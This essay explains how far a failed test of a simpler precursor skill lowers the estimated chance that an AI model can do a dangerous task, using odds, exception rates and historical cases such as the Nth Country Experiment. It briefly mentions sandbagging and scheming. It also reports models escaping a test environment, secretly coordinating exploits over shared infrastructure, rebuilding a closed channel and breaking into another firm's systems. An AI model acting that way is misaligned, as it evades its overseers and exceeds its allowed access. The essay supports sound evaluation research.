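# Near-necessary precursor skills: how much a failed test should lower the estimate that an AI model can do a dangerous task

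## What is a near-necessary precursor, and why do safety arguments rely on one?

Before an AI developer releases a new model, it usually tests whether the model could help someone cause serious harm, for instance by breaking into a power company's computers or designing a biological weapon. Testers usually test a simpler skill that the harmful task seems to require, rather than the task itself. If the model fails, the developer argues that it can't do the harmful task either. How much the failure proves depends on how often a model could do the harmful task without the skill. If a model could never do so, failing the test shows that it can't do the task. A skill that a model could rarely do without is a near-necessary precursor, and failing a test of it is evidence whose strength one can try to estimate.

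In the power company example, the threat task is breaking in through a software flaw, and T is the proposition that the model can do it. It seems an attacker must find a flaw before exploiting it, so finding flaws is the precursor skill, and A is the proposition that the model has this skill. A precursor test checks whether the model has the skill. For example, testers might give it a few dozen files of source code, one of them with a planted error, and ask it to point to the faulty line. Most of the literature uses the wider term "proxy task", which covers any safe task that stands in for a dangerous one.

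Developers have good reasons to use a stand-in. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) note in *Safety Cases* that directly testing whether a system can develop a bioweapon would be dangerous. Breaking into a live network without the owner's consent is a crime, even as a test. Realistic tests are also slow. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) write in *Safety case template for frontier AI* that experiments in which people work on a task with a model's help are expensive and methodologically hard. By contrast, a computer can grade a "capture the flag" exercise at once by checking whether the model retrieved a string of characters hidden in the target system.

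*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a framework for measuring how much an AI system adds to a person's ability to do harm, recommends proxy tasks as the ethically acceptable option but acknowledges that they do not always predict real-world outcomes. It therefore recommends measuring how similar tasks are to one another, and extending a finding to dissimilar tasks only after the proxy has shown strong predictive performance on similar ones. Its example of strong performance is an R² above 0.25 on fresh data, which means that the proxy accounts for more than a quarter of the variation in the results. That may be a sensible threshold for a useful predictor, but a proof would need a far higher one.

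Test results of this kind become evidence in a safety case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) describes a safety case as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that the risk of using a system in a particular setting is acceptably low. Nuclear operators and aviation firms have written them for years. The simplest argument in an AI safety case is the inability argument, which is that the model is safe because it is not capable enough to cause the harm, even with every safeguard removed. Clymer and colleagues compare it to the claim that a robber will not steal a diamond because the robber is an infant.

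Few developers write the argument out in full, but many depend on it. The AI Security Institute, the British government's AI evaluation body, points out in its *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* that anyone who uses capability tests to show that a system is safe is implicitly making an inability argument. In a recent example, according to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic ran several evaluations of its model Claude Mythos 5.1 and concluded that it could not replace the very specialised expertise that a well-resourced team needs for a novel chemical or biological weapon.

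An earlier Anthropic risk report concentrated on AI research as an "early proxy" for the automation of research in general. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the evaluation organisation METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe is very low but finds the report's evidence inadequate to establish that.

### The argument as developers write it

The standard form of this argument comes from Clymer and colleagues. A red team, a group of people who think like attackers, lists the strategies by which users or the AI system itself could cause an unacceptable outcome if nobody restricted the system. It then designs proxy tasks, chosen so that a system that can't do them can't carry out the strategies either. The developer shows that the system fails these tasks even after fine-tuning, which is extra training, here on examples of people doing the tasks correctly. For the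 argument to hold, fine-tuning must reliably bring out whatever ability the system has, the system must not acquire the ability later while it is in use, and the red team must be roughly as good as real adversaries at thinking up strategies.

The paper's examples show how much a safety argument depends on the design of its proxies. For a terrorist who asks a chatbot for a bioweapon recipe, the example proxy is scoring above 50 per cent on a set of questions about bioweapon development. For an AI system that earns money and copies itself across the internet, it is setting up an account on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs. The paper makes clear that these are only sketches. Even so, a score below 50 per cent does not by itself show that a model cannot write a usable recipe, so a safety argument using that threshold would have to justify it.

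The premise about the red team also matters, because a skill may be needed for every strategy on the list but not for one that nobody thought of. Clymer and colleagues accept that red teams will inevitably miss some strategies.

Goemans and colleagues give a template of such an argument for cyberattacks. It starts with the claim that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk and supports that claim in three steps. The first step breaks the risk into risk models, each with a threat actor, a way of doing harm and a target. In their worked example, the system helps a technical non-expert discover and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure as effectively as a "cybersecurity apprentice", who is one tier up. The second step turns the risk model into two suites of capture-the-flag exercises that serve as proxy tasks, one for discovering vulnerabilities and one for exploiting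 them. Each suite has a threshold that ideally comes from the scores of real non-experts and apprentices. The third step is the evaluation itself, together with a claim that the testers got the system to perform as well as it could.

Each step carries a side-claim that the step is legitimate. For the proxy tasks, the side-claim is that they are adequate if the system's failure to beat the threshold in either suite "implies" that the risk model is of no concern. On the plainest reading, failure in one suite is enough, so discovery and exploitation each count as indispensable. But the same paper introduces proxy tasks as tasks on which performance is "correlated" with the dangerous capability, and elsewhere calls adequate ones "strong indicators" of it. Correlation is not enough to support the conclusion, which follows only from implication. The paper is more careful one level up, where it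 reasons that a system incapable of the easiest attacks is "unlikely" to be a high concern elsewhere. It also acknowledges that treating every claim as simply true or false is a simplification.

### Why the inference needs strict necessity

The argument has two premises: if the model can do the threat task, it has the precursor skill, and it does not have the skill. It follows that the model cannot do the threat task. This form of argument, called modus tollens, is valid, so it would be inconsistent to accept both premises and reject the conclusion. Clymer and colleagues require that a model unable to do the proxy task also be unable to carry out the strategy. This is the first premise in another form, because it means that any model able to carry out the strategy can also do the proxy task.

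That premise would be false if even one model could break into the power company without being able to find flaws. The argument therefore depends on strict necessity, which means that every model that can do the threat task has the precursor skill.

If models able to break in can usually, but not always, find flaws, then a model's inability to find flaws does not prove that it is harmless. Without more information, we cannot even conclude that the model is probably harmless, because if nearly every comparable model could break in, a model that lacks the skill might well be one of the exceptions that can break in anyway. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) stated that current tests were not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

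The most basic skills are the easiest to defend as strictly necessary, but testing for them is the least useful. A model that cannot read computer code at all will surely not find and exploit a flaw in it, but every current model of any interest can read code, so a test of that skill would not show that any of them is safe. Testers have to try harder skills to find one that a capable model lacks, and the harder the skill, the more likely it is that the harm can be done without it. For example, an attacker can look up a published flaw instead of finding a new one.

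### Near-necessity and its three rates

A precursor skill is near-necessary if nearly all, but not all, of the models that can do the threat task have it. Three probabilities make this definition precise.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| ε | exception rate | the probability that a model lacks the precursor skill, given that it can do the threat task: P(not A, given T) |
| b | lack rate | the probability that a model lacks the precursor skill, given that it cannot do the threat task: P(not A, given not T) |
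| s | miss rate | the probability that a model which has the precursor skill fails one run of the test: P(fail, given A) |

A skill is strictly necessary when ε equals zero and near-necessary when ε is small but above zero, with no agreed cut-off for "small". ε is the probability that a model that can do the threat task lacks the skill. It is easily confused with the probability that a model lacking the skill can do the task, which is the number a decision-maker would like to have. The two can be very different, just as the share of surgeons who are under thirty differs from the share of people under thirty who are surgeons.

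An evaluator also needs the lack rate to compare with ε. If models that can't break in lack the flaw-finding skill no more often than models that can, then a model's lack of the skill is no evidence that it can't break in, however small ε is.

The miss rate depends on the test, not on the threat task. A model can have a skill and fail to show it. Whether it shows the skill depends heavily on elicitation, the prompting, tools and training that testers use to bring out a model's best performance. Goemans and colleagues distinguish ordinary under-elicitation, where the testers did not try hard enough, from sandbagging, where the model underperforms on purpose. Fine-tuning reduces both problems but does not eliminate them. Clymer and colleagues note that a model might be able to do the task using a method missing from the training examples, or that the examples might be too few or too similar.

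An inability argument thus makes two inferences. The first is that a model that fails the test lacks the skill, and the second is that a model that lacks the skill can't do the harm. Better elicitation strengthens only the first. If a developer fine-tuned a model to find flaws and its continued failure convinced everyone that it couldn't, ε would not change.

### What a passed test shows, and precursors as early warnings

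A model can pass a test of a necessary precursor skill and still be harmless. It may be able to find a flaw, for example, but not use it to get through a power company's defences. A skill that guaranteed the dangerous capability would be sufficient for it, which is a separate property from being necessary. Writers on safety cases sometimes confuse the two. Clymer and colleagues say that developers can easily provide evidence of a dangerous capability by showing that a system succeeds at an array of proxy tasks. That is fair if the tasks cover nearly the whole job, but it does not follow from the condition they place on proxies, which concerns only failure.

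Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, use precursors for a different purpose. They propose that developers break each dangerous capability into "precursory capabilities" and tell government AI safety institutes as soon as a model under development shows one. They define these as "but for" skills, meaning simpler skills without which an action is impossible. For example, a thief who wants to empty a vault needs locksmithing, which requires dexterity and a knowledge of locks, and before any of that the thief must be able to see or feel the vault. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, repeats the definition and recommends that standards bodies draw up a common list for company safety policies to adopt.

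The definition is as strict as the one in the inability argument, and the example does not fully meet it, since a thief who has bribed a guard for the combination needs no locksmithing. An early warning can still be useful when the definition is only loosely met. If the model acquires the skill, the response is to tell someone and investigate further, so a false alarm does little harm. But there will be no warning if a model gains the dangerous capability without the precursor skill. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a survey of open research questions, called it unclear whether precursor capabilities will always precede and predict dangerous ones.

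A developer who treats the absence of an early warning as proof of safety is making an inability argument, and the exception rate matters as much for it as for any other. Google DeepMind, for example, sets "alert thresholds" below the capability levels it considers critical. Barrett and colleagues report that, in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the company treats a result below the alert threshold as grounds to assume that models developed before the next round of tests will not reach the critical level either.

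### Odds and likelihood ratios

If a failed test is evidence rather than proof, we need to measure how strong that evidence is. The usual measure uses odds, the ratio of the chance that something is true to the chance that it is false. A probability of 20 per cent is odds of 1 to 4, and 50 per cent is odds of 1 to 1.

A neighbour's windows are dark one evening. When she is at home, this happens on perhaps one evening in ten, because she sometimes goes to bed early. When she is away, it happens on eight evenings in ten, because she sometimes leaves a lamp on. The likelihood ratio is the probability of dark windows if she is at home divided by the probability if she is away, which is one-eighth. Multiplying the prior odds that she is at home by this ratio gives the posterior odds, which take the dark windows into account. A ratio below 1 lowers the odds, a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged,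 and a ratio above 1 raises them. A lit window is a near-necessary sign that somebody is at home, so its absence is strong evidence that nobody is, but not proof.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures safety tests in this way, dividing the probability of a result if the risk is elevated by its probability if the risk is acceptable. This ratio gives the strength of a clean result as evidence, which is considerable for common harms and close to nil for very rare ones. On Kaur's analysis, a test is more valuable the more sharply it separates the two hypotheses. If a procedure succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models, its failure provides no evidence about whether a model is safe.

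For a precursor test, the two hypotheses are T, that the model can do the threat task, and not T, and the result is a failure. If the skill is strictly necessary and the test never misses it, a model that can do the threat task cannot fail, so the ratio is zero and the odds drop to zero whatever they were before. If the exception rate is above zero, the ratio is positive, and the odds after a failure depend on how likely the dangerous capability seemed before the test.

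## Why can a dangerous task sometimes be done without a skill it seems to require?

A skill usually looks indispensable because people picture one way of doing the task, typically the way a professional would do it. In the power company example, that way starts with finding a flaw. But an attacker needs only the result, and any other way of getting it makes an exception possible. The exception rate ε depends on how many other ways exist and how often models can use them.

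### Ways around a missing skill

Often the simplest way to do a task without a skill is to use the work of someone who has it. An attacker can look up a flaw that someone else found and published, scan a network for known weaknesses with a free program, or buy unpublished flaws from a criminal. A model that cannot find the error planted in a test file may still be able to pick the right flaw from a list of known ones. Unless the testers give the model such a list, they learn nothing about this route from its failure.

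Borrowing can also become easier while the models stay the same. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which presents a set of questions about knowledge useful for making weapons, responds to critics who think the "true" bottleneck for a biological weapon is getting materials and equipment. It argues that such bottlenecks may not last, because laboratory automation and outsourcing are advancing and amateur laboratories are multiplying. It adds that some kinds of knowledge help a person get around the bottleneck. An exception rate that was accurate when estimated can therefore be too low a few years later.

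A model can also make up for a weakness with a strength. Suppose a model is poor at spotting errors in unfamiliar code but very good at comparing two versions of the same program. When a software company issues a security update, the model can identify what the company repaired, and so where customers who have not installed the update are still exposed. It would still fail a test of spotting errors in one file at a time. In experiments, AI models have solved whole problems while failing the parts.

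Sometimes the task does require the skill, but at a lower standard than the test sets. A car thief has to be able to drive, though not well enough to pass a driving test. Testers have to choose a pass mark, and they may set it too high. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which beginners had to measure out small volumes of liquid accurately before they went on to other laboratory tasks. The original limit was an error of 5 per cent, but so few people met it at first that the researchers raised it to 10 per cent on the second day. After ten days, people who had missed even that limit could start the next tasks anyway.

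A model can make up for low reliability by making many attempts. If it succeeds on a fraction p of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that succeeds 1 per cent of the time therefore has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, 63 per cent in a hundred and 95 per cent in three hundred. A tester who gives this model five attempts and expects it to succeed on most of them will almost certainly conclude that it lacks the skill.

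Scientists already work this way with AI. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports an experiment published in August 2026. The researchers used AI models to propose thousands of genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, then made and tested nearly 300 of them. Sixteen worked, and this success rate of about 5 per cent was good enough because the laboratory could tell which ones worked.

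Repeated attempts can make up for a model's unreliability only if the attacker can recognise a success, each attempt takes little time and money, and failures do not alert the defenders. The outcomes of the attempts must also be independent. Suppose that the model always succeeds against one target in a hundred and never against the others. Its average success rate is still 1 per cent, but a hundred attempts on the same target leave the chance of success at 1 per cent. An attacker who tries a hundred different targets once each has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. An unreliable model is therefore more useful to a criminal who will rob anybody than to a saboteur who wants to attack one particular power company.

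Evaluators can remove some of these exceptions by lowering the threshold for having the skill. If the precursor skill is "can find a flaw at least once in a hundred tries", a model that finds one on its fortieth try has the skill and is no longer an exception. But more of the models that cannot do the threat task will also have the skill, so the lack rate b falls along with ε and fewer models fail the test. Lowering the threshold does not remove exceptions that come from borrowing. Testers would have to remove those by giving the model the tools, documents and helpers that an attacker would have.

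### Necessary for whom?

The helpers available depend on who is using the model. A former engineer at the power company may remember a flaw that nobody repaired but be unable to write the code to exploit it. He needs a model that can write the code, whether or not it can find flaws. If the company has repaired every published flaw, a teenager who knows nothing about the company can't succeed with the same model unless it can find a new one. The exception rate ε for flaw-finding is therefore high when the engineer is the user and close to zero when the teenager is, so an estimate of ε means little until the evaluator has specified the user.

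CSIS describes an actor's resources, such as expertise, money, materials and staff, as rungs on a ladder leading to a gate, the point at which a given harm becomes feasible for that actor. A state or a criminal organisation already has many of the rungs, while a novice has few, and AI can add some of the missing ones. A failed precursor test shows that the model cannot supply a particular rung, which matters only if the actor lacks it. The researchers in the August experiment had expert staff, specially trained models, equipment for synthesising DNA and a laboratory for screening the results. Someone without these could have done nothing with a list of genomes of which 95 per cent were useless.

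When a person is involved, T should mean that the person can do the task with the model but could not do it without. Otherwise every model would count as dangerous, because a state weapons programme that needs no help could do the task with any of them. CSIS likewise asks evaluators to measure the risk that a model adds beyond the tools an actor already has.

A safety case often deals with only one kind of actor. In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) consider scheming, in which AI systems covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend. They acknowledge that many of their scenarios could also arise from human misuse or from people and AI working together, but they cover only cases in which the AI is the primary actor. One argument they sketch is that a system without enough awareness of its own situation cannot scheme. That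 is plausible for a system acting alone, which would have to work out for itself when its overseers were watching, but an accomplice on the staff could tell it. The restriction is reasonable, but anyone who applies the argument to a wider range of threats has to show again that this awareness is necessary.

A model without a human accomplice may still get help from other models. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to a timeline that CSIS cites, models in training had been using shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits weeks earlier. OpenAI closed the channel, but its agents recreated it within days and later used it in the break-in. If agents differ in skills or tools, one can supply what another lacks. Copies of the same model mostly share the same weaknesses, so testing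 one copy is less misleading when all the agents are alike.

### The Nth Country Experiment

Past beliefs about what weapons work requires give some idea of how far to trust present ones. After the Second World War, many people believed that the atomic bomb had a secret that one country could pass to another on a few sheets of paper. A country without the secret or experience of weapons work would presumably be unable to design a bomb. In 1964 a weapons laboratory in Livermore, California, began the Nth Country Experiment, named for the unknown number of countries that might get the bomb next. Its managers wanted to test whether "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons", in the words of the 1967 report quoted by the Nuclear Museum, could produce a credible design from unclassified information.

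Declassified records published by the National Security Archive (2025) describe the experiment. The laboratory chose two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, and a third joined them the next year. They could read anything in the open literature and use the laboratory's computers, but they had to avoid classified information. They and the committee monitoring them communicated only in writing, so that nobody's facial expression could give them a hint. In April 1967, after about three person-years of work, they submitted their design for a "hypothetical test". One of them later recalled that James Frank, a veteran weapons designer at the laboratory, told them it would have produced an explosion of the same order as Hiroshima.

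Stober (2003), in *No Experience Necessary*, took the Nth Country Experiment to show that three young physicists with no nuclear knowledge could design a working bomb. The Energy Department blacked out nearly everything in the 1967 report that is needed to judge whether the design would have worked. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012) disagrees with Stober in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*. He points out that two Livermore scientists who reviewed the design got different results from their own calculations and thought the physicists' confidence in its explosive power was unwarranted. He found nothing in the report to suggest that anyone except the physicists expected the design to work as planned. The only other evidence he had was a remark that one of the physicists remembered decades later. He concluded that there was no evidence of success, but did not claim to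 know that the design was a failure.

The records released in 2025 partly answer him. When Frank introduced the physicists' briefings to government officials in the late 1960s, he told them the experiment had been a success, and the State Department called the design "workable" in a notice of one briefing. Frank was well placed to judge. But the technical findings are still secret, and a laboratory can call an exercise a success without meaning that the bomb would have gone off at full power. It seems more likely than not that the design would have produced a nuclear explosion of some size, but the public evidence is far from proof.

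If the design would have worked, neither secret information nor weapons experience was strictly necessary to produce it. But one success is not enough to estimate an exception rate, particularly when the laboratory had picked the people. Frank suggested that not just any three physicists could have done it, and according to the records, these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. Their talent compensated for their inexperience. They also had two advantages over the wartime designers. Two decades of published research on explosives and reactors supplied much of what else they needed, and, more importantly, they knew that a bomb was possible. Burr (2003), in *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns*, calls this the most important nuclear secret of all, and it had been public since August 1945.

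Designing a bomb is also only part of building one. Wellerstein stresses that a design on paper is far from a finished weapon, and both he and the Archive consider obtaining nuclear material much harder than designing the bomb. The experiment therefore refuted an inability argument based on access to secrets, but not one based on access to nuclear material.

The standard of success also matters. The organisers asked for a "militarily significant" weapon because they worried about new nuclear states, but Wellerstein observes that a much smaller explosion could satisfy a terrorist. The physicists also chose the harder of two known types of bomb, partly because it was a more interesting problem, and said they could have finished the easier one much sooner. If they had failed, a government might have concluded that outsiders could not design any bomb, when the failure would have shown only that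 these physicists could not design the harder type.

### The dispute over hands-on knowledge in biology

Frank doubted that blueprints alone would be enough. He told his audiences that a stolen set might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people thought understanding was much harder to transfer. The Archive connects his remark with what scholars call tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and from one another and find hard to write down. A baker's feel for when dough is ready is one example. In a biology laboratory, the usual examples are keeping samples free of contamination and judging by eye whether cells are healthy.

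Some inability arguments about AI now treat tacit knowledge, or hands-on skill, as the precursor. If making a biological weapon requires this skill and a chatbot can supply only text, then a novice with a chatbot will fail no matter how much information the chatbot has. A milder version treats hands-on skill as one obstacle among several. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that the language models of the time did not meaningfully increase the risk of a biological attack beyond what the internet already allowed. It stressed that an attack requires more than information, and that no harm can occur until someone has made and released something physical.

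More recent evidence also suggests a gap between writing a protocol and carrying it out. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts who used a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. Carrying out the protocol would take much more, including materials, hands-on technique and repeated checking, according to CSIS.

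In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by the research organisation RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments which count on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work to build a bomb. They also examine earlier efforts to write down the steps for producing dangerous viruses. From these cases they list the elements that make a technical project succeed, and argue that language models can describe those elements in words. They then questioned three models from 2024 about a laboratory procedure relevant to producing dangerous viruses, and judged the models' instructions accurate. They conclude that such models could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon.

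The Norwegian case shows that a person can do difficult and dangerous chemistry without the training that experts would expect. But it covers only chemistry, and it came to attention because the man succeeded, so it doesn't show how many people tried something similar and gave up. The conversations with the models show what the models could explain, but not whether a novice could act on the explanation.

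Much of the disagreement is about whether tacit knowledge can't be written down or just hasn't been. Brent and McKelvey think that words can convey a great deal of it. *The WMDP Benchmark* makes a similar assumption, since it claims to test some tacit knowledge, such as how to troubleshoot an experiment, with written questions. If they are right, a document or a chatbot can supply knowledge that used to come from an experienced colleague. No text can give someone steady hands, but a person can acquire them through practice. In both cases, lacking the knowledge or skill slows the novice down and makes failure more likely. It would be a strict barrier only if neither explanation nor practice could overcome it.

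### What 153 novices could do in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues tested how much laboratory work beginners can do with help from text. Between June and August 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience access to a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to work out which supplies they needed. They worked alone and could make as many attempts as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

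The tasks used harmless materials to stand in for the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. In the group with language models, 4 of 77 people completed all three (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6 per cent). A difference of one person is no evidence of an effect in either direction. Both rates were far lower than expected.

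| Share completing the core tasks | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by subject experts and practised forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

With so few successes, the researchers calculate that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. After seeing the results, they pooled all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that access to language models multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. The 95 per cent credible interval, the range that contains the true figure with 95 per cent probability if the statistical model is right, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. Access may therefore have made people somewhat less successful or more than twice as successful, but a modest benefit is most likely.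 People with access also tended to get further through each task, even when they did not finish it.

The overall result supports the view that laboratory work is hard for beginners. More than nine in ten failed to complete the core tasks, even though they were given the equipment and supplies. The results for the separate tasks fit less well with the argument from tacit knowledge. Growing cells depends on clean technique and judging cells by eye, so the researchers had expected beginners to find it difficult without a mentor. Yet 55 per cent of the internet group managed it, as did 69 per cent of the group with language models. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, above any single language model. Videos and repeated attempts evidently replaced much of what people used to learn from a mentor.

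Assembling DNA was much harder, and fewer than one in five people in either group succeeded. Part of the difficulty was choosing the right fragments and chemicals, and the language models often gave participants wrong answers about this. A better model could remove that obstacle without improving anyone's manual skill.

Reasoning ability also seems to have made up for some lack of experience. People who scored higher on a test of non-verbal reasoning did better at growing cells, while prior experience of biology made no detectable difference. But this evidence is limited, because the researchers admitted only people with very little experience, and small differences among beginners may not matter much. A comparison with trained biologists might give quite different results.

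The trial could overstate or understate how often real attackers would succeed. They would have to obtain their own materials, set up a laboratory and join the separate tasks into one project, which would make success rarer. But they might also have more than eight weeks, more skill in using AI and better models. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst that leading models could enable.

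The figures of 5.2 and 6.6 per cent are success rates among people who began without laboratory skills, not exception rates. The exception rate is the share of people without the skills among those who succeed. Calculating it also requires knowing how many skilled people there are and how often they succeed. Suppose that in two populations, 6 per cent of unskilled people and 80 per cent of skilled people can do a task, so the trial's result would be the same in both. In the first, with 900 unskilled and 100 skilled people, 54 unskilled and 80 skilled people can do it, and the exception rate is 40 per cent. In the second, with 100 unskilled and 900 skilled people, the numbers are 6 and 720, and the exception rate is less than 1 per cent.

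A beginner who succeeded in the eighth week may have learned the skill by then. Their success shows that prior training is unnecessary, but it does not show that anyone can do the task while lacking the skill. Showing that would require testing people's skill at the time they succeed.

The measuring task at the start of the trial comes closest to allowing this, because people who kept failing it could eventually move on. One could calculate what share of the people who succeeded in growing cells had never met the standard for measuring liquids. That share would be an estimate of the exception rate for accurate measuring, with people in place of models and growing cells in place of the threat task.

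## How much should one failed precursor test lower the estimate?

Once an evaluator has an exception rate, from a laboratory trial or another source, working out the effect of a failed test is mostly arithmetic. The arithmetic is easier to follow with counts of models than with probabilities.

### Counting a hundred models

Suppose 20 out of 100 models can break into the power company. Nineteen of those 20 can find flaws and one can't, so the exception rate ε is 5 per cent. Of the other 80, 16 can find flaws and 64 can't, so the lack rate b is 80 per cent.

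| | Can break in | Can't break in | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can find flaws | 19 | 16 | 35 |
| Can't find flaws | 1 | 64 | 65 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

An evaluator picks one of the 100 models at random. Before any test, the chance that the model can break in is 20 per cent. If the evaluator then learns for certain that the model can't find flaws, it is one of the 65 that lack the skill. One of those 65 can break in, so the chance falls to 1.5 per cent.

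If the model has the skill, it is one of 35, of which 19 can break in, so the chance rises to 54 per cent. The estimate falls to 1.5 per cent in 65 cases out of 100 and rises to 54 per cent in the other 35, and the average has to remain 20 per cent. A developer who finds a failure strongly reassuring therefore also has to treat a pass as a serious warning.

Among the models that lack the skill, the odds of being able to break in are 1 to 64. The 1 is the number of capable models multiplied by ε, and the 64 is the number of incapable models multiplied by b:

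posterior odds = (20 × 0.05) / (80 × 0.8) = (20/80) × (0.05/0.8) = 1/4 × 1/16 = 1/64

The same steps work for any numbers, which gives the general rule:

**posterior odds = prior odds × ε/b**

The ratio ε/b is the likelihood ratio for the finding that a model lacks the skill. In the example it is 0.0625, so the finding divides the odds by 16. The next table keeps b at 80 per cent and shows how the estimate changes with the exception rate and the prior.

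| ε | ε/b | Estimate from a 20% prior | From a 50% prior | From an 80% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0125 | 0.3% | 1.2% | 4.8% |
| 5% | 0.0625 | 1.5% | 5.9% | 20% |
| 20% | 0.25 | 5.9% | 20% | 50% |
| 50% | 0.625 | 13.5% | 38.5% | 71.4% |
| 80% | 1 | 20% | 50% | 80% |

In the last row, capable and incapable models lack the skill equally often, so learning that a model lacks it does not change the estimate. In the 20 per cent row, four-fifths of capable models have the skill, and many people would say that the task normally requires it. Yet an evaluator who began at 50 per cent and learned that the model lacked the skill should still put the chance that it can do the task at one in five.

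### Why a low exception rate is not enough

Suppose that ε is still 5 per cent but only 10 per cent of the incapable models lack the skill. Then 8 of the 80 incapable models lack it, along with 1 of the 20 capable ones. Only one of these nine models can break in, so a model without the skill has an 11 per cent chance of being able to. The ratio is 0.5, which means the finding only halves the odds. A developer who shows that nearly every capable model has a skill therefore still needs to find out how many incapable models lack it.

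The exception rate alone limits how strong the evidence can be. Since b can't exceed 100 per cent, ε/b can't be smaller than ε. If at least 5 per cent of capable models lack the skill, then learning that a model lacks it can lower the odds by at most a factor of 20, however common that lack is among incapable models.

This limit is useful because the exact numbers are open to dispute. The outside reviewers in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* compared how likely each piece of evidence would be if a claim were true and if it were false. They published no point estimates because they thought the probabilities were too subjective and the pieces of evidence too dependent on one another. The main disputes were about whether the tests measured the right thing. These are good reasons not to publish one figure for a whole safety case, but weaker reasons not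 to give a range for a single test, since even a rough lower bound on ε can show that a developer has claimed too much.

A developer might choose an easier skill to lower the exception rate. This works only if ε falls faster than b. The figures below are invented and all assume a prior of 20 per cent.

| Skill | ε | b | ε/b | Share of all models lacking it | Estimate for those that lack it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
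| Find a subtle flaw in a large program | 40% | 98% | 0.41 | 86% | 9.3% |
| Find a planted flaw in one file | 5% | 80% | 0.0625 | 65% | 1.5% |
| Recognise a textbook flaw in ten lines | 2% | 10% | 0.2 | 8% | 4.8% |

Both rates fall with each row, while the ratio falls and then rises. The hardest skill is a poor choice because many models can break in without it. The easiest skill has the lowest exception rate, but nearly all the harmless models have it too, so only about one model in twelve would fail the test.

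A graded result can be more informative than a pass or fail. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends setting several checkpoints on the way to success, so that testers learn how far a model got. Suppose that 40 of the 65 models without the flaw-finding skill can't work out what the program does, while the other 25 find the right part of the file but not the faulty line. If the one model that can do the dangerous task is among the 25, the estimate is 4 per cent for a model that finds the right part of the file and close to zero for one that can't work out what the program does. If the developer reports both results only as "failed", the estimate for each is 1.5 per cent.

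### Tests that miss the skill

So far we have assumed that the evaluator knows the model lacks the skill. But a real test can also fail a model that has the skill, with probability s, the miss rate. We assume that a model without the skill fails every run, that runs are independent for a model with the skill, and that s is the same whether or not the model can do the dangerous task.

A model that can do the threat task may then fail n runs in a row because it lacks the skill, which has probability ε, or because it has the skill and the test misses it every time, which has probability (1 − ε)sⁿ. For a model that can't do the threat task, b takes the place of ε. Dividing one total by the other gives the likelihood ratio:

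**ratio after n failures = [ε + (1 − ε)sⁿ] / [b + (1 − b)sⁿ]**

If ε is 5 per cent, b is 80 per cent and s is 30 per cent, the 100 models would on average behave as follows.

| Runs, all failed | Capable models that fail them all | Incapable models that fail them all | Ratio | Estimate from a 20% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 | 68.8 | 0.39 | 8.9% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 64.4 | 0.094 | 2.3% |
| 10 | 1.0 | 64.0 | 0.0625 | 1.5% |

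After one run, most of the capable models that have failed have the skill and were unlucky. Two more runs remove nearly all of them, so repeating the test is worthwhile at first. By the tenth run, the only capable model left is the one that can't find flaws, and it would fail any further runs too. The ratio therefore can't go below ε/b, however often testers repeat the test. More runs make it more certain that the model lacks the skill, but they don't show whether it can break in without it.

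Ten failures should lower a prior of 20 per cent to 1.5 per cent. A common error is to treat each failure as fresh evidence about the threat task and multiply the odds by 0.39 every time, as for the first failure. That would lower the estimate to about 0.002 per cent after ten failures, and it would already be below the floor after three. The error is to assume that the runs are independent among all capable models, when they are independent only among models that are alike in having or lacking the precursor skill. A capable model that fails once is more likely than other capable models to lack the skill, and so more likely to fail again.

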